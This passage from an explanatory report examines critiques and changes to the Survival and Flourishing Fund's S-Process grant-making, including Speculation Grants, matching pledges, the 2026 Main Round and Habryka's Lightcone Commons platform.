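The two most detailed assessments come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender in 2021-H2, and Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and served in both of Rogstad's rounds. Both like the basic design. Mowshowitz mostly complains about the behaviour it encourages in applicants, while Habryka blames the people who run SFF, including Rogstad. Neither discusses how well Rogstad judged applications.

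### Mowshowitz on the 2021-H2 round

The six Recommenders in 2021-H2 had about $9.6 million to allocate, or $1.6 million each if they had equal shares. They held four meetings, each lasting hours, and spent many more hours on reading, research and calls with applicants. Mowshowitz found this a lot of work, but still far too little for the amount of money involved. SFF has since doubled the number of Recommenders, but the money has grown faster, to about $2.9 million per Recommender in 2025.

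He also thought that the procedure rewarded applicants for asking for a lot, because the default value curve fell in a straight line to zero at the largest amount an applicant could use. If a charity needs $200,000 and a Recommender enters that as the limit, the last few thousand dollars are valued at almost nothing, and the charity will probably get less than it needs. If the same charity can describe some use for $400,000, its 200,000th dollar is valued at half as much as its first, and it has a good chance of getting the full $200,000 or more.

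Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz thought they clearly didn't bend it enough. SFF was planning to let them draw any downward-sloping curve. That would fix the arithmetic, but a large request would still influence what people considered a reasonable grant.

Mowshowitz believed that the round had too much money for the number of good applicants. He wrote that any Recommender who controlled the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore only had to seem better than leaving the money unspent, and the Recommenders mostly looked for reasons to say no. Applicants benefited from having a familiar kind of project with an easily understood story about its impact. A vague doubt about an applicant's competence could badly hurt an application, which put ambitious projects with a high chance of failure at a disadvantage.

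This may seem odd, since the S-Process is supposed to favour whatever one Recommender is excited about. Mowshowitz agreed that an excited Recommender helped, but an applicant could do well without one when money was plentiful. The problem should therefore shrink as the number of good applicants grows, and by 2024 he was seeing many more of them.

Mowshowitz's broadest complaint was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had largely captured the round, even though SFF has no formal connection to it. By his count, most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding. He disagrees deeply with the movement, so he was inclined to see this as a fault.

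Relying on reputation has some justification, since a track record is evidence and investigating a stranger takes hours that the Recommenders didn't have. But this means the shortage of time favours insiders. Mowshowitz published his advice on how to get funded partly because otherwise only insiders would know it. His first tip was to apply, since applying took little effort and the grants were large.

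He had only praise for how his colleagues did the job, given the assumptions most of them shared. He said they took it seriously, helped each other think and didn't try to game the system. He also found that arguments in the discussions changed where money went. He returned as a Recommender in 2024 and 2025.

### Habryka on SFF's management

Habryka told Chen in 2026 that he was "generally very proud" of his work on the S-Process, but he objected that SFF had been too risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants it allowed.

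One of Habryka's two main examples was a recent policy under which, as he described it, SFF would permanently ban people for anything remotely like advocating violence, even a joke in which a fictional character advocated it. He thought rules like this made people afraid to speak and gave them a way to attack each other.

The other was a decision about Speculation Grants, which SFF makes before a round ends so that applicants needn't wait for the result. Habryka said that SFF had abruptly blocked these grants to all advocacy organisations, when about 25 of them were expecting money. He guessed that this affected between $3 million and $10 million. The decision finally persuaded him to set up his own funding platform.

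The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the 2026 Main Round gives his account some support. Four groups that work to influence AI policy received recommendations in 2025 but not in 2026: the AI Policy Institute ($1.635 million in 2025), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000), Encode ($516,000) and the Secure AI Project ($383,000). They may not have applied, or the Recommenders may have lost interest. SFF didn't exclude all advocacy, because PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, got $1.497 million.

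The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains why SFC, the company that runs SFF's operations, sometimes turns down grants. SFC says it takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to make, and may refuse to handle one if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Where people disagree about a grant, it consults trusted outside organisations, especially those working in the same area. This is a reasonable defence of some discretion, although those organisations may be allies or competitors of the applicant. It doesn't settle whether SFC was right to stop a whole category of grants at short notice.

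Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, has also published an update, *What to Expect from SFC*. According to SFF's home page, it covers SFC's attitude to risk and autonomy, and improvements to its software and procedures. These topics are close to Habryka's complaint, but SFF doesn't present the update as a reply to him. Neither Critch nor Rogstad appears to have responded publicly.

Habryka also complained that applicants had to enter the same information in several places and could lose a grant by missing something. Chen, who had applied and had helped others apply, called it the most complicated application he had ever seen. But he liked that SFF gave unrestricted money and that Speculation Grants came fairly quickly.

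Habryka also called it "insane" that SFF wanted every Recommender to read every application. Commenters on *Lightcone Commons* (2026), his launch post for the new platform, corrected this and some other claims. At least one of them wrote as a member of SFF's team. Recommenders had to skim every application but didn't have to evaluate them all, and a "rubric" that Habryka criticised was probably an optional checklist for improving their notes. He edited the post in response. Habryka is well informed about SFF, but he was promoting an alternative to it.

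### Speculation Grants, tracks and matching pledges

SFF has changed its rounds a great deal since Rogstad was a named Recommender. Some of the changes relate to these criticisms, though SFF doesn't describe them as responses.

Most recipients of Speculation Grants get the money within a month of approval, compared with six to eight months for a full round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Speculators, some of whom are anonymous, approve these grants. Tallinn or an "SFF Advisor" chooses the Speculators. SFF has used that title for Critch and Rogstad, so Rogstad may have helped choose some of them.

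A Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant's place in the next round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A Recommender can add an application without one, but SFF says this is rare. An outsider therefore has to convince only one Speculator, but the Speculators are people whom Tallinn and his advisers already trust, so it is unclear whether this makes the insider problem better or worse. The guarantee makes Habryka's complaint more serious, because an organisation that SFF bars from Speculation Grants could lose the guaranteed place as well as the early money.

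SFF has run two specialised tracks alongside its Main Track since 2024, each with three Recommenders of its own. Freedom Track Recommenders look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and Fairness Track Recommenders look for ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people. Both groups can fund any eligible application, and in 2025 they often funded work outside their track's subject.

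The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to distribute $2 million to $4 million each that year. According to SFF, the three Freedom Recommenders, including Mowshowitz, directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six on the Main Track, while the Fairness Recommenders directed $1.8 million. Applications that targeted freedom alone got only $1.11 million, so the tracks seem to have affected who made the decisions more than which subjects got money. MIRI, for example, got $1.561 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track.

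In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. SFF said it wanted to diversify the kinds of organisations it funds and reach some that might not have found support before. This at least addresses the narrowness Mowshowitz complained about, though the combined $6 million to $12 million is small compared with the Main Round.

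Matching pledges began in 2025. The Funder promises to match donations that an organisation raises elsewhere, at a rate such as 0.5, 1 or 3 times, up to a fixed amount. SFF hopes this will encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28%, was in matching pledges.

Applicants who chose a pledge got a boost in the S-Process, because the software took into account the outside money they would have to raise. The boost could easily overstate the pledge's benefit. Suppose SFF offers $100,000 at a rate of 1, and the organisation raises $100,000 to claim it. If donors would have given $60,000 of that anyway, the pledge has brought in only $40,000 of new money. A commenter on Habryka's launch post who had received an SFF pledge thought much of the matching did not lead to extra donations. Mowshowitz had complained that applicants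 gained by claiming they could spend more, and the boost also gave them a reason to claim they could raise more.

### The 2026 Main Round

SFF estimated that its 2026 Main Round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, but now expects to distribute $63.64 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a Funder. Moskovitz had previously given over a billion dollars through Coefficient Giving, a large grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

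The amounts on SFF's list add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share alone was above the top of the estimate, but it was almost the same as the $34.33 million SFF recommended on his behalf in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that it distributed more than it had estimated in 2020-H2, when Rogstad was a Recommender, and in every main round from 2022-H2 to 2024. In 2023-H1 it distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million. This suggests that the Funders often liked what they saw enough to spend more, though the estimates may have been cautious.

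Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, got $3.682 million in the 2026 Main Round, the largest total of any recipient. Moskovitz provided $3.011 million of it. Habryka's criticism evidently didn't stop SFF from recommending money to his organisation. But few if any recipients seem to have closer ties to the S-Process, so the grant also fits Mowshowitz's worry about insiders.

### Lightcone Commons

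Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same basic process as SFF. In his launch post, he tells former SFF evaluators that the biggest change is that they can stay involved continuously rather than joining for a single round. He plans to hold a round every three months.

Habryka also explained that when several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $10 million in total and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another is giving $5 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller one about $33,300. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

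On SFF's 2026 list, the two Funders' shares vary widely. Tallinn contributed $19,000 to the research group Dovetail and Moskovitz contributed $1 million, while Oath Technologies received $2.732 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz. Such differences could also arise under Habryka's rule, where shares depend partly on how much each funder wants a project to get, so they don't show that SFF splits costs differently.

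Under the rule, funders may still be tempted to let others pay. If the larger funder in the example pretended to have no interest in the project, the smaller one would have to cover the full $150,000. Habryka's main safeguard is that funders can revise their plans whenever another funder does, and a round ends only when all of them approve the result. The platform's website, Lightcone Commons, calls the rule imperfect but "good enough".

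Habryka also dropped several SFF practices that he disliked. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, matching pledges get no special treatment, and evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. No funder or evaluator can veto a grant. But Habryka still has a good deal of discretion, because he selects most of the evaluators and his organisation can refuse to process a grant, much as SFC can. If it refuses, a funder could still pay the recipient directly.

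Evaluators get 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. On $20 million of grants, the evaluators would get $400,000 and the platform $600,000. Paying evaluators should make it easier to find people who can spend enough time on the work, which was one of Mowshowitz's concerns. But an evaluator earns nothing when a funder decides to keep the money, so the fee weakens the incentive to say that the remaining projects aren't worth funding.

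Many of the same people are involved in both platforms. For the first round, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Mowshowitz signed up as an evaluator. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and aimed to announce the grants in late October 2026. The platform has since chosen the grants and published a report on what it funded, but it is too early to know whether its choices were better than SFF's.

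### Has anyone measured the results?

There doesn't seem to be any published study of what S-Process grants have achieved. The closest thing is *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which found that about $29 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round went to work on AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. This breakdown helps to show which causes SFF's Recommenders and Funder cared about, but not whether the grants accomplished anything.

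Speculation Grants offer a limited check on whether different evaluators agree. In 2025, SFF had already paid out $6.15 million that the Recommenders later endorsed, and $0.59 million more than they thought the recipients should get. These figures imply 91% agreement, but the entire $0.59 million went to seven organisations on the final list, so the rate excludes any group that got a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation. The true rate could be considerably lower. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that the grants did good, since the Speculators and Recommenders could share the same mistaken views.
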